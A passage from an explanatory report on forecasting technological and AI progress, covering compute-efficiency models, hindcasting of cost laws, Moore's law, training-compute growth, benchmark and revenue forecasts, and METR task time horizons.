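where γ is the exponent. Second, algorithmic efficiency improves only through experiments that use compute. In the standard economic model of research, which they adopt, better algorithms become harder to find as efficiency rises. Efficiency can then keep growing at a steady rate only if experimental compute grows too, and the two rates are proportional. When compute growth halves, both terms in the brackets halve.

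The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, under which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability arrives seven years late. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings come after the slowdown. If each doubling takes 14 months instead of 7, a milestone two doublings away comes 14 months late, and one ten doublings away comes almost six years late.

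Whitfill's group tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share their algorithms but differ in compute. A fit with one slope for both families and all benchmarks explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and 95% after a correction for how each model divided its compute between model size and training text. The slope γ was 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8.

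The line levels off slightly for the largest models. If this bend is real, additional compute yields smaller gains at larger scales, and a slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. Most of the horizons in the test are also estimated from other benchmarks rather than measured directly.

A good fit within each family supports the first assumption but provides little evidence about the second, because the algorithms don't change within a family. The historical trends can't settle the question either, because compute and horizons both grew exponentially, and any two exponential trends produce a power law whether or not one caused the other, as with Sahal's identity.

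The second assumption has a large effect on the forecast. If γ stays at 0.454, horizons double every seven months and compute grows fourfold a year, then efficiency must be growing about 3.4-fold a year. If efficiency keeps growing at that rate regardless of compute, a fall to twofold compute growth lengthens the doubling time only to 9.5 months.

| If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year | Fall in horizon growth | New doubling time |
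|---|---|---|
| Efficiency depends only on compute | 50% | 14 months |
| Efficiency depends on compute and research staff | 45% | 12.7 months |
| Efficiency growth does not depend on compute | 26% | 9.5 months |

The middle row uses Whitfill's own estimate for the case in which OpenAI's research staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year.

The experiments on transformers and LSTMs favour the first row because they link most past efficiency gains to larger training runs. The most serious reason to doubt that row is that AI systems now do part of the research. Whitfill's group says that the model rules out a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves its own software without additional compute.

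*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models that possibility and finds that it occurs in 49% of simulations based on recent trends. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. This result does not directly contradict Whitfill's model, because Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and not the compute their experiments would need, which is the bottleneck in Whitfill's model.

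Recent horizons don't fit strict proportionality well. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but 131 days since 2023, which means that horizons have grown about 50% faster since 2023 than over the whole period. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match. Total research compute, the input in Whitfill's equation, may have grown faster than the compute for individual training runs, or reasoning models may have achieved longer horizons with the same amount of compute.

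This also changes the starting point for a forecast. If the doubling time is 131 days, halving compute growth would lengthen it to 262 days, or less than nine months, even if efficiency depends entirely on compute.

### Resources and efficiency in equal parts

In *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity*, Ege Erdil, an economist and AI researcher, observes that progress in many fields divides about evenly between using more resources and using them better. Computer chess is one example. The best program of 1997 was rated about 2500 on the hardware of its time. Stockfish 8, a much later program, would have reached about 3000 on the same hardware, and it reached 3400 on hardware from 2015. Better software therefore added about 500 points and better hardware about 400.

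In computer vision, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 60% of the progress from 2012 to 2022 to more compute and data and 40% to better algorithms. Similarly, one study attributed growth in output per worker in China and India about equally to capital and productivity, although less favourable estimates for China attribute 75% to capital and 25% to productivity.

Erdil tentatively explains the even split using the same economic model of research as Whitfill's forecast. If people divide a growing budget sensibly between resources and efficiency, each contributes to progress in proportion to its returns to investment, so equal contributions imply similar returns. Erdil sees no reason in principle why the returns should be similar, and the examples are ones Erdil happened to notice, not a systematic sample.

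Language models fit the pattern only loosely. Ho and colleagues attribute slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute to physical compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) provides a clearer counterexample. It found that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithms shared by all developers became only 7.5 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 81% of the combined gain and shared algorithms for 19%. Developers' private methods add to the algorithmic share, since the compute needed for the same ability differed by up to 61-fold between models.

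Douglas and Verstyuk's model of AI research leaves even less for efficiency to explain. In the model, a 1% increase in computing resources raises the output of papers and patents by 0.2%. Output doubled once for every five doublings of computing resources, so the growth of computing alone can explain the whole trend.

The split also depends on what counts as a resource. If the resource is compute, its fivefold yearly growth accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute, and the threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency accounts for the rest. If the resource is money, better chips count as efficiency, and the 3.5-fold growth in spending accounts for about 46%. With the sixfold estimate of algorithmic progress, spending's share drops to 37%.

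## How forecasts are tested on past data

Researchers can test a forecasting method on past data instead of waiting to see whether its forecasts come true. They pick a past date, forecast using only the data available then, and compare the forecast with what happened. This procedure, called hindcasting, can show which law gives the best forecasts and how large their errors usually are.

### Hindcasting step by step

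Suppose a product cost $165 in 1985, $100 in 1990 and $75 in 1995. A hindcast from 1990 has five steps:

1. Hide all the data after 1990.
2. Estimate the rate of improvement from the rest. Here it is ln(165/100)/5, or 0.10 a year.
3. Extend the trend. The forecast for 1995 is 100 · e^(−0.5), or $61.
4. Uncover the actual cost and record the logarithm of its ratio to the forecast. The error is ln(75/61), or 0.21, because the product cost 23% more than forecast.
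5. Repeat for every other target year, then move the starting date forward a year and begin again.

With logarithms, a forecast of twice the actual cost counts as just as wrong as a forecast of half.

One series yields many hindcasts. If the analyst estimates each rate from five yearly changes, 20 years of data allow 105 hindcasts and 10 years allow only 10. Long series therefore dominate the results unless the analyst reweights them. The hindcasts also overlap. A price jump in 1993 affects every forecast that starts before it and ends after it, so 105 errors from one series contain much less information than 105 independent errors.

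A good fit to past data is a weaker test because the same data determined the curve. Adding a parameter never makes a least-squares fit worse, but it can make forecasts much worse. Nordhaus's regression of cost on both time and cumulative production is a good example. Suppose cost has fallen at a rate of 0.10 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.30. If u is the part of the decline due to time and w is the experience exponent, the model fits perfectly whenever

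u + 0.30w = 0.10.

One solution is u = 0.10 and w = 0, which attributes the whole change in cost to time. Another is u = −0.20 and w = 1, which implies that cost would rise by 22% a year if production stopped. In real data, small chance variations determine which combination the regression produces. If production growth then slows to 0.15, the first solution predicts that cost will fall to 37% of its present level in ten years, and the second predicts that it will rise to 165%.

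### A contest between six laws

Nagy and colleagues used hindcasting to compare six laws on their 62 technologies. For each starting year, they fitted every law to all the earlier data and forecast every later year in the series.

| Law | Cost depends on | Performance in hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | cumulative production | best overall |
| Lagged Wright | cumulative production up to the previous year | close to Wright |
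| Moore | time | close to Wright, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | annual production | worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | annual and cumulative production | worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production | dropped for overfitting |

Nordhaus's model fitted the past data well, but its forecast errors were large and inconsistent, so Nagy and colleagues removed it before the final comparison. That comparison used 37,745 forecast errors, 7,549 for each of the other five laws.

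The five laws performed similarly. Goddard's law was significantly worse than the others at short horizons, which suggests that cumulative production contains information that annual production lacks. The extra parameter in Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's law probably made its forecasts worse. Moore's law, which here means any exponential fall in cost over time, was borderline significantly worse than Wright's as the horizon lengthened.

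To describe how errors grow, Nagy and colleagues took the absolute value of each logarithmic error and then its square root. On average, this square root follows a straight line:

√|log error| = α + β · (years ahead).

The intercept α was between 0.16 and 0.19 for all five laws, and the slope β was between 0.024 and 0.028. The paper's abstract gives the slope as "2.5% per year", which is easy to misread as meaning that forecasts get 2.5% worse each year.

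To get an error in cost, one has to square the result and undo the logarithm. The logarithms are to base 10, since an error of 0.5 in the paper means that the forecast is about three times the actual cost. With α = 0.175 and β = 0.025, the typical errors are:

| Years ahead | Square root of log error | Log error | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 1.23 |
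| 10 | 0.425 | 0.181 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.675 | 0.456 | 2.9 |

A typical ten-year forecast is therefore too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, and a typical twenty-year forecast by a factor of almost 3. These factors assume base-10 logarithms; with natural logarithms they would be only 1.2 and 1.6.

Forecast error depends much more on the technology than on the law. The slopes for the five laws give typical error factors of 2.7 to 3.5 after twenty years. Slopes for individual technologies differ from the average by −0.018 to +0.015, which gives twenty-year factors from about 1.3 to 9. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

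### A random walk with drift

An average error is of limited use to someone forecasting a particular technology. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for the likely error from the technology's own history and tested it on 53 technologies. They assume that the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift:

ln y(t) = ln y(t − 1) − r + n(t).

Each year, the logarithm of cost falls by r and receives a random shock n, whose standard deviation is σ. Shocks are permanent, so a forecast should start from the latest cost rather than from a trend line fitted to the whole history. Farmer and Lafond found that this gives more accurate forecasts than a regression on time, especially at short horizons.

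If the forecaster estimates r from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error in log cost is

σ² · (τ + τ²/m).

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. One occurs each year and adds σ² to the variance, so τ years of shocks add τσ². This part of the error would remain even if the forecaster knew r exactly.

The second term, τ²/m, comes from estimating r. The estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is σ²/m. An error in the yearly rate adds up each year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. This term is much smaller than the first when the forecast covers a much shorter period than the data, and equal to it when the two periods are the same length.

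For example, suppose cost has fallen at r = 0.10 a year with σ = 0.15, and the forecaster has m = 20 yearly changes and looks τ = 10 years ahead. The variance is

0.15² · (10 + 100/20) = 0.0225 · 15 = 0.3375.

The central forecast is that cost will fall to e^(−1), or 37%, of its present level. The standard deviation is 0.58 in the natural log of cost, which corresponds to a factor of e^0.58, or about 1.8. Cost should therefore end up within one standard deviation of the forecast, between 21% and 66% of its present level, about two-thirds of the time. There is a 4% chance that cost will not fall at all.

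The factor rises from 1.8 to 2.3 with only five yearly changes to estimate r. It would still be 1.6 with unlimited data, so most of the uncertainty in this example comes from future shocks. In practice, σ is also an estimate, which makes large errors more common than a normal distribution implies, though this matters mainly for very short histories.

### The correction for correlated noise

The simple formula assumes that a shock in one year has no bearing on the next. In the data, good years tend to follow good years, partly because many of the figures are averages over a calendar year, which spreads a sudden change over two observations. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's noise include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock:

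n(t) = v(t) + θ · v(t − 1),

where the shocks v are independent. Correlated shocks cancel out less often, so errors grow larger. For long histories and horizons, the variance rises by a factor of about

(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²).

Their preferred value is θ = 0.63, which almost doubles the variance. In the example, using the full formula raises the one-standard-deviation factor from 1.8 to 2.2, and the chance that cost will not fall rises from 4% to 10%.

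The value of θ is uncertain. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the size of the errors in their hindcasts. When they estimated θ from the yearly changes and averaged across technologies, they got only 0.25, which predicts smaller errors than the hindcasts produced. The gap may arise because rates of improvement sometimes change, which the model does not allow for. If so, the larger θ compensates for errors that have little to do with correlation between neighbouring years. The 0.63 figure is therefore useful for correcting past forecasts, though it describes individual technologies poorly.

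### One distribution for every technology

Most series are too short to test the formula on one technology at a time, so Farmer and Lafond pool errors across technologies. They first divide each error by the size that the formula predicts for that technology and horizon, because an error that is ordinary for memory chips would be unusually large for beer.

Suppose that forecasts for Japanese beer and DRAM, a type of memory chip, are both wrong by a factor of 1.5 after five years, with rates estimated from five yearly changes. The noise σ is 0.05 for beer and 0.38 for DRAM, so under the formula without correlation, the beer error is 2.6 times its predicted size and the DRAM error is 0.34 times its predicted size. If the model is right, errors divided by their predicted size follow the same Student t distribution for all technologies and horizons. This distribution resembles a normal distribution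 with fatter tails.

The researchers made 6,391 forecasts, each based on six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Because these forecasts overlap, ordinary significance tests would be misleading, so the researchers simulated thousands of datasets with the same number of technologies and years. They made the same forecasts from the simulated data and checked whether the real results looked unusual in comparison.

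The rescaled errors were consistent with the predicted distribution when θ was 0.63, but not when it was 0.25 or 0. The overall size of the errors is not independent evidence, because the researchers chose θ to match it. But this single value worked at nearly every forecast horizon, when it could easily have matched the errors at five years and missed them at fifteen.

The only sign of systematic error was that actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at long horizons. This bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and fewer technologies have enough data to test longer horizons.

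Forecasts also improved when the researchers used more history, up to the 16 yearly changes in the longest test they present. If rates of improvement changed often, old data would eventually make forecasts worse, so this result supports using the whole record, at least for series of this length.

The pooled results let forecasters attach probabilities to a forecast. For solar modules, with r = 0.10, σ = 0.15 and 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond calculated a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level. They also compared solar with an imaginary rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not getting cheaper on average. Solar has an even chance of being cheaper than this rival after ln(3)/0.10, or 11 years.

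### Faster technologies are noisier

Technologies that improve faster also have larger yearly shocks. Across the 53 technologies, the relation is roughly

σ = 0.02 + 0.76r,

with an R² of 0.87. The table applies it to a ten-year forecast from 20 yearly changes, including the correction for correlated noise.

| Rate r | Expected noise σ | Central forecast, share of present cost | One-standard-deviation factor | Chance that cost does not fall |
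|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.04 | 74% | 1.2 | 9% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 37% | 1.6 | 2% |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.7% | 8 | 1% |

The future cost of a fast-improving technology is much harder to predict than that of a slow-improving one, but we can be more confident that it will fall. If the cost is forecast to fall 150-fold and turns out to be 8 times higher than forecast, it has still fallen about 19-fold.

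Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relation in advance. They suggest that investors may accept more risk where progress is likely to bring higher returns, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

The choice of technologies probably makes the relation look tighter than it is. The 53 are those whose improvement was statistically significant, and a slow technology with a lot of noise rarely passes that test. American corn, which was excluded, improved at 0.02 a year with σ = 0.17, about five times what the formula predicts. But this selection can't fully explain the relation, because the test would not have excluded fast technologies with little noise, and the data contain hardly any. A few very fast technologies, such as transistors and DNA sequencing, also raise the R² considerably. A fit on logarithmic scales, which gives them less weight, has an R² of 0.73.

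### Adding production to the forecast

Lafond and colleagues built the equivalent method for Wright's law. The yearly change in log cost is now −w times the growth of cumulative production, plus noise. If production has grown steadily at a rate g and will grow at a rate g′ in future, the error variance is

σ² · (τ + (τ²/m) · (g′/g)²).

When growth continues at its old rate, g′ equals g and the formula is unchanged. If growth speeds up, the second term increases because the forecaster applies an uncertain exponent to a larger change in production. In the earlier example, without correlated noise, doubling the growth rate raises the one-standard-deviation factor from 1.8 to 2.3. A government that plans to push production far above its trend can therefore expect a lower but less certain cost.

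In hindcasts for 51 technologies, Wright's law did only slightly better than the time trend. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. An earlier study by Alberth, which Lafond and colleagues cite, found Wright's law far better, but it forecast cost after a given number of doublings of production rather than after a given number of years.

The slight advantage of Wright's law in hindcasts overstates how useful it is for predicting cost at a given date. The hindcasts used actual later production, which a real forecaster would not know. Any error in forecasting production adds to the error in cost and could easily outweigh the advantage.

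*From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 paper on space launches, relies on such a production forecast. It cites earlier research as suggesting that Wright's law forecasts best. Its central projection is that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040, if payload keeps growing by 13.3% a year. If cumulative payload grew at half the assumed logarithmic rate, the same exponent would give about $1,070 in 2040. The paper also considers faster and slower growth, as any forecast from Wright's law should.

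*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* searched 5,498 articles and found only 25 relevant studies of trend extrapolation. It concludes that no method is generally accepted as the best, and that newer methods based on machine learning need more evidence before they can be called better.

### Checking a solar forecast from 2013

Besides testing forecasts on past data, Nagy and colleagues published a forecast of future prices in 2013. Using data from 1977 to 2009, they projected that electricity from residential solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (with a range of 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (with a range of 0.4 to 11). The ranges cover errors of typical size, so an outcome outside them would not be especially surprising.

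*U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System and Energy Storage Cost Benchmark* (Feldman, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2021) put the actual cost in early 2020 at 13.5 cents for an American home with average sunshine and no tax credit. The cost was 11.0 cents in sunny Phoenix and 14.5 cents in New York.

These figures are in 2019 dollars, while the projection appears to come from the data in Our World in Data's *Cost of generating electricity (new capacity) using photovoltaic cells in the US* (2026), which are in 2005 dollars. Consumer prices rose by about 31% between those years, so 13.5 cents becomes 10.3 cents in 2005 dollars. The actual cost was therefore about 1.7 times the central forecast and inside the projected range, although the unadjusted average seems to fall outside it.

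The forecast was too low even though solar power got cheaper at least as fast as expected. According to Feldman and colleagues, the residential cost fell from 50.9 cents at the end of 2009 to 13.5 cents in early 2020, a rate of about 0.13 a year. The projected fall from 6 cents to 2 cents over the 2020s implies a rate of about 0.11 a year.

Most of the error must then come from the starting level. Solar costs had risen above their trend by 2009, and the projection began from the trend line, so it included a sharp drop in the first year. A random-walk forecast would have started from the latest cost and been higher. The historical series may also rest on different assumptions about sunshine or financing, which would shift the level.

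The forecast was closer for large solar plants. Nagy and colleagues wrote that industrial-scale solar power typically cost about two-thirds as much as residential, which implies a forecast of 4 cents for 2020. The benchmark for utility-scale plants was 4.7 cents, or 3.6 cents in 2005 dollars.

Home solar systems fell in price more slowly because panels are only a small part of their price. Between 2010 and 2020, panel prices fell by 85% and the cost of a complete utility-scale system by 82%, but the cost of a complete home system fell by only 64%. By 2020, panels made up 15% of the price of a home system, and finding customers, permits, labour and overheads made up much of the rest. The parts that improve slowly come to make up most of the total, as with the motor in the cordless drill.

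The U.S. Department of Energy's residential target for 2030 is 5 cents in 2019 dollars, or 3.8 cents in 2005 dollars. That is nearly twice the projected 2 cents but well inside the range. Because the range is so wide, an outcome inside it will be only weak evidence for the method.

### Technologies missing from the data

Hindcasts can only cover technologies with historical data. Nagy and colleagues included every technology they could find with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, so a product that failed after four years could not qualify, even if its early trend was promising. Many of the series also come from published studies of experience curves, and researchers have more reason to publish a curve when costs fall. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their data probably have "a strong sample bias".

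Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further. Of their 66 technologies, they dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. This is reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but the test used each technology's full history, so a forecaster in the middle of that history would not have known which technologies would pass. Nuclear power is the most important omission because many people expected it to get cheaper. For several decades, expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

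The surviving sample is also narrow. About three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972. Farmer and Lafond repeated their test 10,000 times, each time discarding a random half of the technologies, and the growth of errors stayed much the same. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual series, but this check can't reveal a bias shared by the whole database.

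Poor data can also make forecasts look worse than they are. A television made in 1970 is a different product from one made in 1950, and some series record prices instead of costs. Farmer and Lafond expect better measurements to reduce the errors, although the data would still be missing technologies that failed.

The failures missing from the database matter most for forecasts of young technologies. Suppose the formula, with its correction, gives a new technology a 10% chance of being no cheaper in ten years. If one in five such technologies stalls completely and never enters the database, the real chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.10, or 28%. The one-in-five figure is invented, because nobody has counted the failures. The adjustment would be much smaller for solar panels, which already have decades of data.

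## How forecasts of hardware and AI have fared

In a hindcast, the analyst already knows the outcome when choosing the method. Forecasts that people published in advance are a stricter test. Most of those for computing and AI depend on some input, such as the size of a chip's features or the compute used for training, and they can go wrong because the forecaster misjudges either how fast the input will grow or how strongly performance responds to it. A rate of improvement is the exponent times the growth rate of the input, so the two errors multiply:

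forecast rate / actual rate = (forecast exponent / actual exponent) × (forecast input growth / actual input growth).

A forecast can therefore be accurate because two large errors cancel.

### Moore's two projections

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50*, he drew a line through five data points, the earliest from 1959. The forecast required the number to double every year for ten years, from about 64. Moore thought the rate would hold for at least that long, but called it "a bit more uncertain" over the longer term (quoted by WikiChip).

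Moore reported in 1975 that his projection had come true. Live Science's *What is Moore's Law and does this decades-old computing prophecy still hold* counts nine doublings rather than ten, which would put the actual number at about half the forecast. Even that error is much smaller than the typical error of about 17-fold that Farmer and Lafond's formula gives for a ten-year forecast from six years of data on a technology that improves this fast.

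In the same year, Moore lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The Computer History Museum's *1965* says the newer data contained more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. The forecast therefore slowed partly because the mix of chips had changed.

Moore's revised forecast held up much longer. Triulzi and Magee's series for microprocessors doubles every 1.9 years between 1972 and 2006. Over thirty years at that pace, the revised forecast would be too low by a factor of only 1.6, while annual doubling would be too high by a factor of about 20,000.

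Mollick (2006) finds the praise for Moore's law "curiously out of place" because Moore had to halve the predicted rate after ten years. This is a fair objection to treating the law as a single forecast that held for half a century. Chipmakers also used the projection as a target, so its success is weaker evidence that an outsider could have predicted progress from the data alone.

### Roadmaps and the price of computing

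The chip industry's roadmaps forecast feature size, the input from which chip performance can be projected. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a retrospective on a 2021 essay about the future of computing power, tracks one target in the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, the successor to ITRS. The roadmap originally projected a half-pitch of 8 nm in 2028 and now projects it in 2033. Counting from 2021, that is 12 years instead of 7, so the original roadmap had features shrinking 1.7 times as fast as the current one does. If the exponent relating performance to feature size is constant, a performance forecast based on the original roadmap would overstate the rate of improvement by the same factor.

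Chips may have kept improving despite the delay. Designers can now route power through the back of a chip, for example, which makes each cell smaller without shrinking the chip's finest features. The retrospective doesn't establish whether the roadmap slipped because scaling had plateaued or because chipmakers had found easier gains elsewhere.

The retrospective's density figures suggest that scaling has slowed a great deal. The densest chips available when it was written were about 35% denser than Apple's M1, the densest chip in the 2021 essay. Doubling every two years would have made them four times as dense as the M1 after four years. Progress was worst in SRAM, the fast memory on the chip itself. SRAM cells were the same size in the later version of the manufacturer TSMC's 3 nm process as in its 5 nm process, and the next generation is expected to bring a gain of just under 20%.

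A forecast of the price of AI computing based on Moore's law would have come close. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, compared with 41% for a doubling every two years. But the forecast would have been wrong about transistor density, which grew at a logarithmic rate of only about 0.075 a year instead of 0.35. Performance per dollar grew about five times as fast as density on the same scale. The comparison is rough, because the densest chips are not necessarily AI chips and the periods differ.

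The retrospective attributes part of the gain in AI chips to specialisation. Manufacturers devoted many more transistors to systolic arrays, grids of simple arithmetic units that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. Chips also do more of their work using numbers with fewer bits, which take less energy and space to process.

In another forecast from 2021, a commenter on the original essay gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would perform about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. The retrospective cites an estimate by the AI model Claude that efficiency had so far risen about 2.9-fold for numbers of a fixed length, and was heading for roughly 8-fold by 2028. On that measure the gain may fall just short of tenfold, but the forecast would look much better if gains from using shorter numbers were counted.

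### The growth of training compute

In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. Growth since then has been much slower. Epoch AI found that the training compute of models that were among the ten largest at release grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If training compute had then grown 11.5-fold a year, the largest model in March 2023 would have needed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4 came out that month and took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the extrapolation was 14 times too high. It was 34 times too high for Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023.

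All of this error comes from the growth of the input, so a forecast can be wrong even when its exponent is exactly right. With a compute exponent of 0.15, growth of 11.5-fold a year would cut reducible loss by 31% a year, while fivefold growth cuts it by 21%.

Epoch AI suggests that early experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. Outliers also made the early trend look steeper. The game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used exceptional amounts of compute, mostly to simulate games, and would have been near the end of a trend fitted in 2018.

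Extrapolating from GPT-3 at four- to fivefold growth a year gives the training compute of both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra to within a factor of two. This is a weak test, because Epoch AI estimated that growth rate from data that included both models. A fairer test uses only models from before GPT-3, when compute was growing 3.2-fold a year for notable models in general and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. These rates give between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The actual figure lies within this range, but a forecaster in 2020 would not have known which rate to use.

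In 2024 Epoch AI recommended that forecasts use growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year as a baseline. Its latest estimate for frontier language models since 2020 is fivefold a year, at the top of that range.

### Predicting loss and predicting scores

Forecasts of a large model's loss have a good record, at least among those developers have published. OpenAI closely predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using smaller models each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also reported that some of the model's abilities remained hard to predict.

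Loss is easier to forecast when its scaling exponent is small. An error of 0.01 in the compute exponent changes the predicted reducible loss by only about 10% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Within a single training project, the developer also knows the input almost exactly, having chosen how much compute to use.

A small error in forecasting how often a model makes mistakes can lead to a large error in forecasting its benchmark score. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. A model that fails at 1% of steps solves the problem 37% of the time, and one that fails at 0.5% of steps solves it 61% of the time.

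Even so, forecasters have sometimes predicted benchmark scores accurately a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted AI results for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The forecast for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, was 1.1, and the actual score was 1.13, on a scale where human experts score 1.

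The survey's forecasts for other benchmarks were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. On Cybench, a set of tasks from cybersecurity competitions, forecasters expected 62% and the result was 82%, so models failed fewer than half as many tasks as expected. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, forecasters expected 88% and the best result was 80.9%. Some forecasters had argued that scores usually approach their ceiling quickly once they start to rise steeply.

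Forecasters did worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. A better figure for the end of that year is about $6.4 billion. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the error came from the outdated starting figure and the rest from underestimating growth.

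### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Most were too low. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

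Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd joined it in August 2025 and predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models passed that by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of experts, superforecasters and the public. Models scored 53% a year before the deadline.

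These forecasts missed because performance had begun to rise more for a given increase in training compute, while compute itself had grown at about the same pace as before. Before the first reasoning models, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 9 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and since then it has risen by about 20. The extra gain may come from reasoning methods, better algorithms or compute spent outside pretraining.

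Todd gives a similar explanation. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the recent acceleration would last, and many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also added percentage points when multiplying would have been better. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecast that adds the same two points to 10% and predicts 12% will be far too low.

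The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of the Millennium problems. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Other forecasts were accurate. Todd and most other forecasters did not expect AI to have a large effect on GDP or employment by now, and according to Todd it has not. The outcomes of three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the stated ranges.

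Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted the dates of 32 milestones, and judges the overall result "just right", so forecasters of AI have not always been too cautious.

The most aggressive recent forecasts have also been too fast. AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a development that the scenario places a year away takes 16 months. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

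Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI might now be speeding up AI research more than the scenario had assumed, which would put reality five months ahead in this respect. The conclusion depends on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The conclusion concerns the pace of research, so it does not contradict the finding that capabilities had lagged behind the scenario.

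### Forecasts of the task time horizon

In METR's original trend, AI time horizons doubled every seven months. Extending that trend from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, gives a horizon of 4.9 hours for February 2026, when METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. A doubling time of four months would have given 10.4 hours, much closer to METR's estimate.

METR mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months in its original report. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that estimate was based on only six data points, so there was good reason at the time to prefer the longer trend.

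Forecasters who work closely with the measure also underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) explains why Cotra abandoned this forecast after little more than a month. The best model's horizon had risen from about 5 hours to 12, and Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by December.

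Neither forecast can be scored precisely. The 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Its suite contained 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. Metavert reports that an early version of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that point.

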